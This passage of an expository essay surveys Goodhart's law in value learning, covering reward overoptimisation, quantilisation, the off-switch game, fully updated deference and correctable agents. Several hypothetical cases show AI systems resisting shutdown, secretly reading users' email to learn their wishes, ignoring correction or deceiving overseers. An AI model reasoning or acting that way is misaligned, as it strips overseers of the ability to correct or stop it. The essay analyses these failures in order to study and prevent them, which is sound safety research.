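
This reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, about one option in a billion has an error more than six standard deviations above average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors are much more common.

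As a simplified example, suppose the agent scores most options perfectly, but one option in 10,000 has a glitch that inflates its score. The glitches vary so much in size that the agent always picks the option with the largest one, whatever its true value. If none of the options it considers has a glitch, it picks the best of them, but if any does, its pick is worth 0 on average, the same as a random option.

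| Options searched | Chance of finding no glitch | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% | about 0 |

More searching helps up to about 1,000 options and does harm after that.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In their model, the agent accepts any option whose score is above a threshold, then raises the threshold. An option's true value and the error in its score are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value eventually falls back to that of an option chosen at random. They call this outcome "catastrophic", though it is no worse than random choice. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

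They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and the language model learns to produce outputs that earn high rewards. To keep the language model's behaviour close to the original, developers penalise its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its output probabilities have changed. But if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous reward. This can make its average reward arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

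*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when more optimisation becomes harmful. In several of its cases, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the true value rises with selection and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the true value rises, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to what the agent would get without optimising.

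For errors like these, they estimate that trouble can begin once the agent keeps a smaller fraction of its options than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the proxy and the true value over all options. With a correlation of 0.9, the agent should keep roughly the top half. With 0.99 it should keep at least the top 14%, and to choose safely from the top 1% it needs a correlation of about 0.99995. An inferred target that agrees with the intended purpose almost everywhere could therefore still be too inaccurate for an agent that picks one plan in a million.

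The limit is much looser in some of the other cases. In one, both the true value and the error follow power laws, and the error has the heavier tail. The formula gives a limit of about one option in 256, but harm begins only when the agent keeps about one option in four million. If the true value has the heavier tail instead, the proxy becomes a better guide as the agent becomes more selective.

### Errors that depend on the true value

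Most of these results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to how good the option is. That is probably false for an agent that infers its purpose. For example, a plan to seal the windows and shut out the dog is bad for the family, and the robot's estimate of it is especially unreliable because the plan is unlike anything in the designers' record.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of this. The error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. The harder an agent optimises in this setting, the worse its results get, without limit.

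Light-tailed errors can also cause harm if they depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study normal errors that may be correlated with the true value. If the true value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, then at high scores

expected true value ≈ apparent value × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

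They assume that the true value varies more than the error, so the factor is always positive and more optimisation helps. If the error varies more, the factor can be negative. Suppose the three errors in the earlier example are perfectly correlated, with a combined standard deviation of 1.5, and have a correlation of −0.8 with the true value, so bad options tend to be overrated. The best-looking of 1,000 options then appears to be worth 2.99 but is really worth −0.70, so the agent would do better to choose at random.

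In an example by Kwa and colleagues, an agent scores very good and very bad options perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on options within one standard deviation of the average. As it demands higher scores, it increasingly chooses overrated middling options, even though much better ones exist.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also examine a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true value is small. In their example, optimisation drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine how bad the result will be.

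A wrong model of a person can produce errors like these. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever she has already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings, the measure correlated at 0.8 with her true satisfaction. The best setting would have given her a satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest measured score gave her 986. The simulation shows how a single wrong number in a model of a person can make little difference for most settings but a large difference for the one that scores highest, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

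### Why true reward rises and then falls

True reward can also fall without random errors if the agent has to trade one good thing for another. Suppose the cleaning robot has 60 units of battery. Cleaning the floors uses 2 units a minute, and cleaning the stairs uses 1. The robot's inferred target gives 1 point for every minute of cleaning, but its designers value a minute on the stairs at only 0.3 of a minute on the floors.

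The robot begins with short runs and gradually lengthens them, adding equal time on floors and stairs because that raises its score fastest. A run with 20 minutes of each uses the whole battery, scores 40 points, and is worth 26 to the designers. After that, the robot can raise its score only by swapping one minute on the floors for two on the stairs. Each swap adds 1 point to its score and lowers the run's value to the designers by 0.4. It ends up spending 60 minutes on the stairs, which scores 60 points and is worth 18 to the designers.

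*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains such falls geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face.

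A smaller angle makes a fall less likely. In the battery example, the angle is about 28°. If the designers valued a minute on the stairs at 0.6, the angle would be about 14°, and each swap would gain them 0.2. The run would then be worth 32 to them when it reaches the battery limit and 36 at the end, so more optimisation would help throughout.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, a path beside a cliff, and worlds with random rules. They generated a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. As they trained agents harder on these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes even small falls. It depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't show how often the true reward would fall with proxies that people or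 AI systems chose carefully.

### Stopping early

If optimisation helps at first and does harm later, the agent could stop before the harm begins. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. The designers first choose *θ*, the largest angle they think there could be between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

gain in proxy reward / distance the policy moves < sin *θ* × size of the proxy reward

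In the battery example, the robot's score rises at the full rate until the battery limit, after which each step adds only about 32% as much. Since sin 18.4° ≈ 0.32, the robot stops at the limit if *θ* is larger than about 18° and continues if it is smaller. This threshold is right because at 18.4° the designers would value a minute on the stairs at 0.5, and each swap would leave them neither better nor worse off.

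The rule prevented a fall in every experiment. But it is designed for the worst case, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. In the battery example, designers who allow for an angle of 28° will stop the robot at the limit. If they really value the stairs at 0.6, they get 32 instead of 36.

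If *θ* is too small, the agent may lose as much as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating *θ* from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Estimating it is hard when the evidence doesn't identify the purpose. For example, the same behaviour can fit a designer who wants speed and one who wants slowness, and those two rewards are 180° apart.

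### Low average error

Testing the inferred target on a large sample of plans and accepting it if the average error is low gives little protection, because the agent doesn't choose its plan at random from the sample.

Suppose the robot can choose among 10,000 plans. The inferred target values 9,999 of them correctly and overrates the last by 100 points, so its average error is only 0.01. The best plan is worth 5. The overrated plan is worth −90 but appears to be worth 10, so the robot picks it, with a regret of 95.

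A low enough average error guarantees low regret. Regret is at most the error on the best plan plus the error on the chosen plan, so it is at most the sum of all the errors. With 10,000 plans and an average error of 0.01, that bound is 100. To guarantee regret below 1, the average error must be below 0.0001, or below 0.000001 with a million plans. It must be even lower if the test includes some plans less often than others, because a large error on a rarely tested plan hardly affects the average.

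Optimisation makes this worse by leading the agent towards plans that are rare in the data. Zhu and colleagues (2023), cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), studied rewards learned from people's comparisons. They found that an agent that trusts the best-fitting reward can fail where one that assumes the worst about poorly tested behaviour succeeds, as long as the data cover the right behaviour.

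### Experiments with language models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect carefully in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as the judge. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The judge's own score first rose and then fell. For the method that keeps the best of *n* answers, it followed

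*R*(*d*) = *d* (*α* − *β* *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at *d* = *α* / 2*β* and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the decline set in later. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

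Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since such errors only slow the rise. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Heavy-tailed errors are another possible explanation, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two open reward models. The scores the models gave to tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extremely high scores but found only small rewards. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues think the fall that Gao and colleagues observed probably happened because the errors depended on the true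 value.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also describes these methods well. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

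Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the agent chooses among options with normally distributed values, as in the calculation with three errors, and learns about them from noisy comparisons. The most it can gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the designers allow. *K* should therefore grow about as fast as log *M*. For an agent that keeps the best of *n* answers, *K* is roughly log *n*, so ten times as many comparisons justify searching at most about ten times as many answers. If the agent searches more than that, it risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

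They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter judge, much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best score the judge gave. It still fitted well when the judge's choices were so noisy that about a third of the labels changed, although a plain logarithm then fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model. The normal model therefore seems to approximate well how the highest achievable score grows with data, but it doesn't explain why scores fall when the agent optimises too hard.

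As of 2026, these experiments still measure how well a reward model learns from a judge that is itself a model. Gao and colleagues mention a further gap, between the labels people give and what they intend, but their experiments don't measure it. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences for later work. For an agent that infers its purpose, this unmeasured gap includes every error in the record.

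### Where the pessimistic argument overreaches

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the results on heavy tails to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. According to the paper, strong optimisation turns the gap between the developers' intent and the system's objective into active harm unless the error has a lighter tail than the true goal. The paper considers a lighter tail unlikely when the goal is to satisfy complex human preferences. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate the tails or predict where the harm will begin. The paper concludes that active harm is a plausible default and that continued optimisation risks an irreversible loss of control.

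A high correlation in testing doesn't make a target safe to optimise. But not knowing how heavy the tails are isn't evidence that they are heavy, and tests by Kwa and colleagues weakly suggest that they were light in two reward models. The paper notes that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions.

The condition about tails is also too strict. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case with exponential errors, the error has a heavier tail than the true value, which can't exceed 1, but further optimisation is merely useless. Independent heavy-tailed errors usually bring an agent back to the level of an average option. An agent does much worse than that only if it overrates bad options in particular. This is a real danger for an agent considering plans unlike anything its designers described, but showing that it happens takes separate evidence, such as tests of whether the agent's largest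 errors fall on the most harmful plans.

The theorems mostly describe what happens as optimisation increases without limit, while a real agent searches a limited number of options. Whether it optimises enough to do harm depends on how many options it searches and how its errors are distributed. There is also little evidence that more capable agents are worse in this respect. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their best score after almost the same amount of optimisation. They tested only two sizes, though, and warn that their results may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

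The turning point can be found in advance only in some cases. Gao and colleagues could predict it because they could always get the true score from the judge, and Karwowski and colleagues' rule needs a limit on the angle between proxy and purpose. Designers can't look up the intended purpose like that, but they can have people check a sample of the plans the agent chooses at each level of optimisation, and stop when the results get worse. This works only if those people can recognise a bad plan and the agent hasn't already carried out one that can't be undone.

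## Fixing the inferred purpose or leaving it open to correction

People can stop an agent whose plans are getting worse only if it lets them. An agent with a fixed purpose has no reason to let them, because it scores any change to that purpose as a loss. An agent that is unsure of its purpose can treat a correction as evidence about what that purpose is, so it has a reason to accept it. That reason weakens as the agent grows more confident, even if it has inferred the wrong purpose.

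### Acting on an uncertain purpose

Suppose the cleaning robot can also carry things to the bin, and it finds loose papers all over the floor of a study. It considers three hypotheses about what its designers wanted: a clear floor, a clear floor without much noise, or a floor with the residents' papers still on it.

The bold action is to throw the papers away and vacuum the whole floor. The moderate action is to vacuum around the papers, which disturbs a few of them. The robot can also ask, which loses 1 point for the delay but reveals the truth, and then take the better action. The payoffs are invented. The last two columns show each option's expected value before and after the robot gathers more evidence.

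| Option | Clear floor | Clear and quiet | Papers kept | Value at 70%, 25%, 5% | Value at 99%, 0.9%, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 8 | −200 | −1 | 9.77 |
| Moderate | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.99 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8.1 | 8.97 |

With the earlier probabilities, a robot that pursues the likeliest hypothesis throws the papers away. It predicts a gain of 10 points, but the expected value is −1 because the 5% chance of losing 200 points outweighs the possible gains. A robot that hard-wires its best guess on arrival makes this mistake. A robot that maximises expected value across the hypotheses asks about the papers if it can, and vacuums around them if it can't.

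A cautious planner, like the one used with inverse reward design, also vacuums around the papers. It won't ask even if it can, because asking scores 1 point at worst and vacuuming around the papers scores 2 at worst.

Now suppose the robot sees residents throwing old papers away, and each observation is twice as likely if the designers wanted a clear floor as if they wanted the papers kept. Six or seven observations would bring the robot roughly to the later probabilities. It would then stop asking, because asking is worth more than the bold action only while the probability of "papers kept" is above 1 in 202.

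A robot that expects to clean a hundred such studies should keep asking for longer, because one answer could settle all of them. At the later probabilities, the answer would save it an expected 20 points, and asking would lose it 1. But it also stops asking eventually, once the probability it gives to "papers kept" falls below about 1 in 20,000.

If the robot's hypotheses include the true purpose, it is sensible for it to stop asking once it is confident. But suppose the designers wanted it to stay out of studies altogether, and that isn't one of its hypotheses. If it asks early, someone tells it to stay out, and it takes this as evidence for "papers kept", its closest hypothesis. It then disturbs a few papers, which is a fairly small mistake. Once it is confident, it doesn't ask, and no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis it doesn't have.

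### Quantilisation

An agent can also protect itself against a wrong target by optimising less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem of a wrong target with an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

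A quantiliser starts from a base distribution *D*, which gives each action a probability, usually based on what people do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by how well they score on its inferred target and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

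Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee this gives. The probability that the agent takes action *a* is at most *D*(*a*) / *q*, so a 0.1-quantiliser takes no action more than ten times as often as people do. It follows that

expected true value ≥ expected score − *k* / *q*

where *k* is the most by which the target overrates people's own actions on average. If that is half a point, the 0.1-quantiliser loses at most 5 points to errors in its target, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 50.

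Suppose people cleaning the study throw the papers away one time in 1,000 and otherwise vacuum around them. A 0.1-quantiliser that is certain the designers want a clear floor throws the papers away 1% of the time. If it is right, it averages 7.03 points, compared with 10 for an agent that always throws them away. If the designers wanted the papers kept, it averages −0.02, compared with −200 for that agent. The limit on how often the quantiliser throws the papers away doesn't depend on its hypotheses about the designers' purpose, so it holds even if the true purpose isn't among them.

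This protection depends on people's behaviour being reasonably safe. *When to use quantilization* explains the assumption: a teacher may leave possible failures out of the reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes she often makes herself. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much the target can underrate an action. Carey proves that if the target could be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

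Repeated choices weaken the protection. A 0.1-quantiliser that chooses separately at each of nine steps can follow a particular sequence up to a billion times as often as people do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the resulting policy.

Carey tested quantilisers on three games with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to hop forward without falling. In all three games, agents that fully optimised the reward exploited it and did badly at the real task, while quantilisers did better. But simple imitation did somewhat better than quantilisation in two of the games, including the only one where the theory gave quantilisers a guarantee. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence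 for limiting optimisation than for quantilisation in particular.

Nobody has an established way to train a quantiliser, either. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem.

### The off-switch game

A quantiliser limits the damage from a wrong target, but people still need to be able to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would want to leave its own off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. She knows *U*, but the robot doesn't. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for 0 points, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for her, so its incentive to wait is

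Δ = E[ *π*(*U*) × *U* ] − max( E[*U*], 0 )

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and *π*(*U*) is the probability that she lets it go ahead.

If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never expects to do worse by waiting for her decision. She will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is harmful, which is what the robot wants. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait.

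For the bold action in the study, Δ, the robot's incentive to wait, is 9 at the earlier probabilities and 0.2 at the later ones. If the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution, Δ also shrinks quickly as the standard deviation falls. When the robot expects the action to be worth 1 point, Δ is about 0.40 at a standard deviation of 2, 0.083 at 1, and 0.004 at 0.5.

An incentive this small disappears if the human makes more than a few mistakes. Suppose the resident chooses wrongly a fixed fraction of the time, however much is at stake. With the earlier probabilities, the robot still has an incentive to leave the decision to her if she is wrong up to 47% of the time. With the later ones, it has an incentive to bypass her if she is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

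Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for normal beliefs with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

Δ = *σ*² × responsiveness − |*μ*| × chance of correction

Responsiveness measures how much more often a person allows the robot's action when its value to her rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a good reason to bypass its passenger. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, the toddler isn't a good judge of driving, and it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

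Designers can't solve this by making the agent permanently unsure. In simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Later papers restated the game more formally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models it as a game of incomplete information, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models it as a game in which the players' moves carry information. The 2025 paper repeats the warning that a robot has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

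### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from whether the human switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Yudkowsky develops this point in his problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI is uncertain about its ideal target, and its designers tell it to let them shut it down because they know something about that target that it doesn't. The AI can agree and still prefer to learn what they know by studying them, then pursue the target itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

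An AI that foresees this may resist earlier. In the study, asking is worth 8.1 points at the earlier probabilities. If the robot could learn the same thing by secretly reading the family's email, with a penalty of half a point, that would be worth 8.6. It would therefore prefer reading their email to asking, and would have a reason to stop anyone who tried to switch it off before it finished.

Uncertainty that no observation could resolve wouldn't help, because an AI that can't learn from people's corrections has no reason to defer to them.

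*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and CHAI, the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. It gives a hypothetical example in which programmers believe they have built an AI that optimises human preferences, but the AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people which colour they like, but not whether they want paperclips.

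Uncertainty is still useful while it lasts, because a robot that asks about the papers does much better than one that acts on its best guess. And if the fully updated target were right, people would have much less need to correct the AI. But getting the AI to learn what people want may be the easy part. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn this, because the knowledge is useful to it.

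Another case of this problem is Kosoy's worry that a PreDCA agent would stop deferring to its makers once it was confident who they were. It would then defer to them only as far as its inferred version of their wishes required. She thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. She also thinks the idea of an AI that accepts correction is too poorly defined for anyone to be sure what solving the problem would mean.

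### Mistakes the agent doesn't know about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents games in which an AI is uncertain about what a human wants and still ignores her. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.

In the basic game, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of games, the programmers have made a sign error that makes the AI value the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty AI is uncertain about what the human wants, but it values the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so nothing she says can change its decision. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human can gain at most 2 from any game, so she loses on average, whatever instructions she gives.

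An ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to do better by ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the command, the human can do well by asking for the safe action and then ordering a shutdown. A working AI earns 1, and a faulty one stops at 0, so the average is 0.9.

This works only if the faulty AI can't avoid situations in which it would receive the command, because it will avoid them if it can. The programmers could reward it for shutting down, but then even a working AI would shut itself down and achieve nothing. They could instead make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the AI would have received by carrying on, but then trivial details determine whether it avoids the command. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the command would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the command if it would gain even a little, perhaps by using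 the button's parts for something else.

Checking the AI's model of people before trusting it can also fail. One proposal has the AI obey people for a trial period and act on its own only if it has predicted their choices well. In one example, the AI's software treats two different actions as the same one. Its predictions all look correct, so it passes the trial, but once it acts on its own it always performs the worse of the two actions. If the better action is shutting down, the AI will never shut down.

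Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code that people can verify. The module should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, and the AI must have no reason to remove or avoid it. The games don't show how to build such a module, though Carey thinks it is feasible to describe one within the framework.

The study shows why designers might want a switch that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the true purpose is missing from the robot's list, and that throwing the papers away would then lose 200 points. By their estimate, letting the confident robot carry out the bold action without a switch is worth about −0.7. With a working switch, the same plan is worth more than leaving the robot off, as long as the designers choose wrongly less than about 48% of the time. The robot gives no weight to the missing purpose,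 so by its own estimate the switch is worth keeping only if they choose wrongly less than about 2% of the time.

### Knowing that the target is a proxy

Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent can do better if it knows what kind of mistakes to expect in its target. Knowing only that the target is a proxy doesn't help much. If the agent expects every plan's score to be wrong by the same amount, it still ranks the plans in the same order.

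*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. Its programmers notice that it would run over a baby, so they add a 100-point penalty for that. The robot goes around the baby and crushes some vases instead. Armstrong suggests the robot should treat the baby as one example of the things people care about but forget to mention.

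In his worked example, the robot meets six types of unfamiliar object. It has learned from other examples that people value about one type in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby. A nine-turn path that crushes two objects therefore has an expected score of

−9 − 10 × 2/6 ≈ −12.3

and this is the best path available. The robot can also learn that people underestimate how much they leave out. Suppose they first say they value one type in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, but after each accident it turns out to be one in three. The robot can notice the pattern and use one in three from then on. The same path now scores about −15.7, and the robot chooses one that crushes only one object.

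This helps because the robot protects things that nobody has mentioned, but it depends on earlier omissions resembling later ones. In a reply, the researcher Wei Dai asked what would happen if people gave a terrible kind of computation a value of 0 and expressed no doubt about it. Armstrong answered that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational" and that he mainly meant to show that Goodhart's law can be defeated in some circumstances.

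Dai also objected that an AI with a permanently vague target could waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. It might even hinder people from working out what they value, because once they did, they would want to change its target. Its safety would depend mostly on the ability to shut it down. Armstrong agreed that the vagueness would never fully disappear, but thought this acceptable if maximising a precise target would probably be disastrous.

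Another reply, by Charlie Steiner, concerned the model of people that the AI uses to make these judgements. The model that predicts people best might be a simulation at the microscopic level that contains no wishes. Steiner therefore suggested choosing models partly for reasons other than predictive accuracy. That helps only if the designers can say which other qualities matter.

Armstrong took the idea further in *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020), a series of posts that considers alignment problems from the perspective of an AI that wants to do the right thing but doesn't know what that is. In one example, the AI has seen surgeons remove tumours with scalpels and has a score based on how few cancer cells remain. It could use a laser, or it could dissolve the patient in acid, which would leave even fewer cancer cells.

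The AI can look at what else was correlated with high scores. Successful patients usually survived for years, thanked the surgeon and paid more tax, but they were also more likely to develop dementia because they lived longer. If the AI tries to preserve these features, it prefers the laser to the acid. But it also makes sure its patients feel some pain, and prompts them to thank it and fill in their tax returns.

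Armstrong proposes asking people which features matter, improving those gradually, and stopping when the usual connections between them start to break down. He thinks this limit is easier to set than a quantiliser's *q*, which has no obvious value. His series starts with an AI that already wants to serve the true goal, so it covers what such an AI could achieve but not how to build one.

He has since developed a related approach called concept extrapolation, in which an agent's goals change as its understanding of the world improves. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), he describes a set of pictures with "happy" written on those of smiling people and "sad" written on the rest. An agent could learn to respond to the faces or to the writing, and the pictures alone don't show which its designers meant.

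### Correcting itself towards its makers' purpose

A more hopeful view is that an agent with a slightly wrong target would correct it. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley argues that sufficiently capable AIs will move towards full alignment if they start close enough to it. The "basin of attraction" is the set of starting points from which this happens.

Dearnaley's AI reasons roughly as follows. It is an artefact, so its purpose is whatever its makers intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake. Its makers were fallible and it is one of the first machines of its kind, so its goals probably contain errors. It should therefore help to find and correct them, and accept being shut down if people think it is dangerous. It can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because judged by their own standard they will always come out best.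 It should instead gather evidence about which set of goals is closer to what its makers would want if they knew more and could think better.

The argument needs three premises:

- The AI is willing to change its goals, and stays willing after each change.
- It cares about what people want when it does so.
- The changes bring it closer to the intended purpose overall and never take it outside the basin.

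The willingness to change and the concern for people don't follow from intelligence, as Soares's example of contraceptive users shows. Dearnaley accepts that the AI must already care about people. He also warns that a model trained mostly on human writing would probably learn self-interest from it, which would almost certainly put the model outside the basin.

The definition of purpose is also a problem. Dearnaley derives the purpose of a made object from its maker's evolutionary fitness, which works for a beaver's dam but is hard to reconcile with a contraceptive. He acknowledges a similar difficulty with people's taste for fattening food. It is unclear whether an AI should serve the taste people have or one that would be better for their survival. Two AIs that resolved this differently could both pursue their makers' purpose and still improve themselves in different directions.

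Progress towards the purpose also depends on whether the AI can detect its remaining errors. Suppose an agent's distance from its intended purpose is *d*, and each revision replaces *d* with *d*² because closer agents make better revisions. This invented model has a basin with its edge at 1. After five revisions, an agent that starts at 0.9 is at about 0.03, while one that starts at 1.1 is at about 21.

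If each revision also adds 0.1 of error that no evidence can reveal, the new distance is *d*² + 0.1. Agents that start below about 0.89 then settle at about 0.11. If the hidden error is more than 0.25, there is no basin, and every agent drifts away. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a well-meaning agent to fix mistakes it can discover. Outside correction is still needed, because some mistakes, such as a wrong rule for interpreting people, also affect how the agent judges its own revisions. Dearnaley himself notes that the AI's willingness to be shut down may last only until it has fully updated.

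### Oblivious agents

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes an agent that never finds out what its reward function is and avoids trying to. Garcia argues that such an "oblivious" agent would become better aligned as it became more intelligent.

The agent has a hidden scoring function *h*, which it can use to rate possible outcomes but can't inspect or change. Once it chooses an action, it forgets the score of the outcome it chose. It can't delete anything else from its memory, and it loses points for anything it learns about *h*. Its total score is

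*h*(outcome) − penalty for what it knows about *h*

If the agent does something its designers dislike, they will correct it and explain what it did wrong, which reveals something about the hidden function *h*. To avoid the penalty, the agent tries to work out what they intend and do that. Garcia claims this works for any *h*, even one unrelated to what the designers want. A more intelligent agent would understand their intentions better, so it would be better at avoiding correction.

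The argument assumes that designers almost always notice and correct bad behaviour. Suppose an outcome they would dislike scores 10 on *h*, one they would like scores 4, and a correction subtracts 20 from the agent's score. If correction is certain, the bad outcome scores −10 overall and the agent avoids it. If the chance of correction is below 30%, the bad outcome has an expected score above 4 and the agent chooses it. The agent therefore learns to avoid behaviour that people will object to, but not bad behaviour that they fail to notice.

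Greater intelligence can make this worse. Garcia shows that, as long as the agent isn't certain it can deceive people, some penalty is large enough to deter it. But the designers have to choose the penalty in advance. In this example, a penalty of 20 deters an agent that puts its chance of getting away with deception at 70% or less. At 99%, the penalty has to be at least 600, and at 99.99%, at least 60,000. With a fixed penalty, alignment improves with intelligence only if the agent's growing understanding of people outweighs its growing ability to fool them.

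An oblivious agent also loses points when people explain its mistakes, so if it has misunderstood their intentions, it has a reason to keep them from telling it. The robot in the study, by contrast, asked about the papers because the answer was useful. Garcia acknowledges that the oblivious agent's best strategy might be to change what people intend, and leaves that problem for later work. He reports no experiments and says it is unclear whether anyone could build the design into a large language model.

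## Finding out what purpose a trained model pursues

Every design for a correctable agent assumes that people can decide how its goal works. Developers of large language models have much less control. They choose how to score a model's outputs, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the scores are high. Because nobody writes down the goal that results, developers have to examine the trained model to find out whether it pursues their purpose, its grader's judgement or something else.

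### Absorbing the objective or modelling it

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways an agent can take in its training objective, the criterion that training selects for. It can adopt the objective as its own goal, or it can only model the objective, as it models other facts about the world. For example, one cleaning robot may have the goal of getting dust into its bin. Another may have learned that dust in the bin earns reward, just as it has learned where the stairs are, but pursue a quite different goal.

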